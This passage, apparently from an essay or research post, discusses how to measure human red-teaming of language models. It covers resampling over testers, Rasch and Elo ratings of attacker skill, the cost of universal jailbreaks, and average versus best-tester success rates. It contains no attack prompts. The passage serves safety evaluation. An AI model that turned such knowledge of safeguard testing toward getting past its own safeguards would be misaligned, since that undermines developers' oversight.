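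Suppose ten testers make 50 attempts on each of two models. Nine of them succeed 10 times on both. The tenth succeeds 45 times on model A and 5 times on model B. The overall rates are 27% and 19%, and resampling single attempts would make the 8-point gap look statistically reliable. Resampling whole testers leaves out the tenth in about 35% of resamples, and the gap is then exactly zero. The results show that one person found an effective way to attack model A, which is worth knowing but is weak evidence about testers in general.

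Dziemian and colleagues also suggest resampling, but over repeated runs of each attack. That would account for chance variation in the model's answers but not for differences between testers. Resampling by tester can only reshuffle the people who took part, so it can't represent a kind of attacker nobody recruited. With very few testers, it also usually gives too narrow a margin of error.

### Rating attackers by skill

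Chess players who have never met can still be compared through their ratings, and attackers could be rated in a similar way. The simplest version is the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each person a skill and each test item a difficulty. Applied to red teaming, with *p* as the chance that an attempt succeeds, it would be

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = attacker's skill − target's resistance.

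If an expert succeeds 50% of the time against model A and 20% against model B, the rating model predicts that a beginner who succeeds 20% of the time against A will succeed about 6% of the time against B. Subtracting the same 30 points from the beginner's rate would give an impossible −10%. Ratings therefore suit low success rates better than a fixed adjustment in percentage points, and they allow comparisons between panels that share only some testers or targets.

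*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) applies a Rasch model to jailbreak results as one way to predict a model's vulnerability from a small number of probes. It rates the 79 target models, not the attackers. Published skill ratings of human attackers are hard to find. The leaderboard for Gray Swan's 2025 contest counted successes, which depend on time spent as well as skill.

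A single rating also can't represent a tester-by-model interaction, but it may still predict results well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) tests Elo, the rating system best known from chess, on real data from games and other contests. Most of the games departed clearly from Elo's assumptions, yet Elo often predicted winners better than more complex systems built to handle those departures. The paper attributes this largely to sparse data, since most pairs of players rarely meet and a complex system has too little to learn from.

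Red-team data are similarly sparse, so a simple rating may be the best available correction for skill. It would help to form balanced panels and to check whether a contest's pool of testers has changed. But it would not be enough to decide a close comparison between two models, because a few testers' particular strengths could affect the results as much as the difference between the models does.

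### The average tester and the best one

All of these remedies improve an average over testers, but a developer may care little about that average. Real attackers, like testers, differ widely in skill. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak and posts it online, everyone else can use it, however many beginners have failed. On this view, it is realistic for a few contestants to heavily influence a contest's results, and correcting for their influence would remove the most important information.

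The basic measure in *AI Security Leaderboard* is the money spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. If $10,000 buys 100 jailbreaks, the average cost is $100. But if all 100 are minor variants of one idea, an attacker starting from nothing may have to spend far more than $100 to find that idea. The paper notes that a real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so it also estimates the cost of finding the first one.

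Models can rank differently by testers' average success rate than by the best tester's. Suppose nine testers each succeed in 10% of attempts against model A and one expert succeeds in 90%, while all ten succeed in 25% against model B. Model A has the lower average, 18% against 25%, but the expert succeeds far more often against it than against B. A company worried about casual misuse might prefer A, and one worried about a determined specialist should prefer B.

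The objection is a good reason to report the best tester's result, but that result depends even more on who does the testing. Suppose testers' true success rates follow a bell curve with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the earlier illustration. On average, the best of ten testers would succeed about 35% of the time, and the best of 100 about 45%. A developer could therefore make its model look safer just by hiring fewer testers, a problem similar to the one with panel size in Anthropic's classifier tests.

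The best tester's rate would also vary more than the average rate, typically by about 6 points from one random panel of ten to another, compared with about 3 for the average. Skill may be distributed less evenly than a bell curve, with a few people far ahead of the rest, and the best rate would then vary even more. Comparing two models by their best testers therefore requires the same people to test both, or large panels of equal size with the same recruitment, time and pay.

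A developer can report the average, median and best results across testers for each model, along with how many people took part and how long each worked. For catastrophic misuse, the best result and the effort behind it deserve the most weight. The average is more informative for prompt injections that thousands of ordinary criminals might send, if the testers resemble those criminals.
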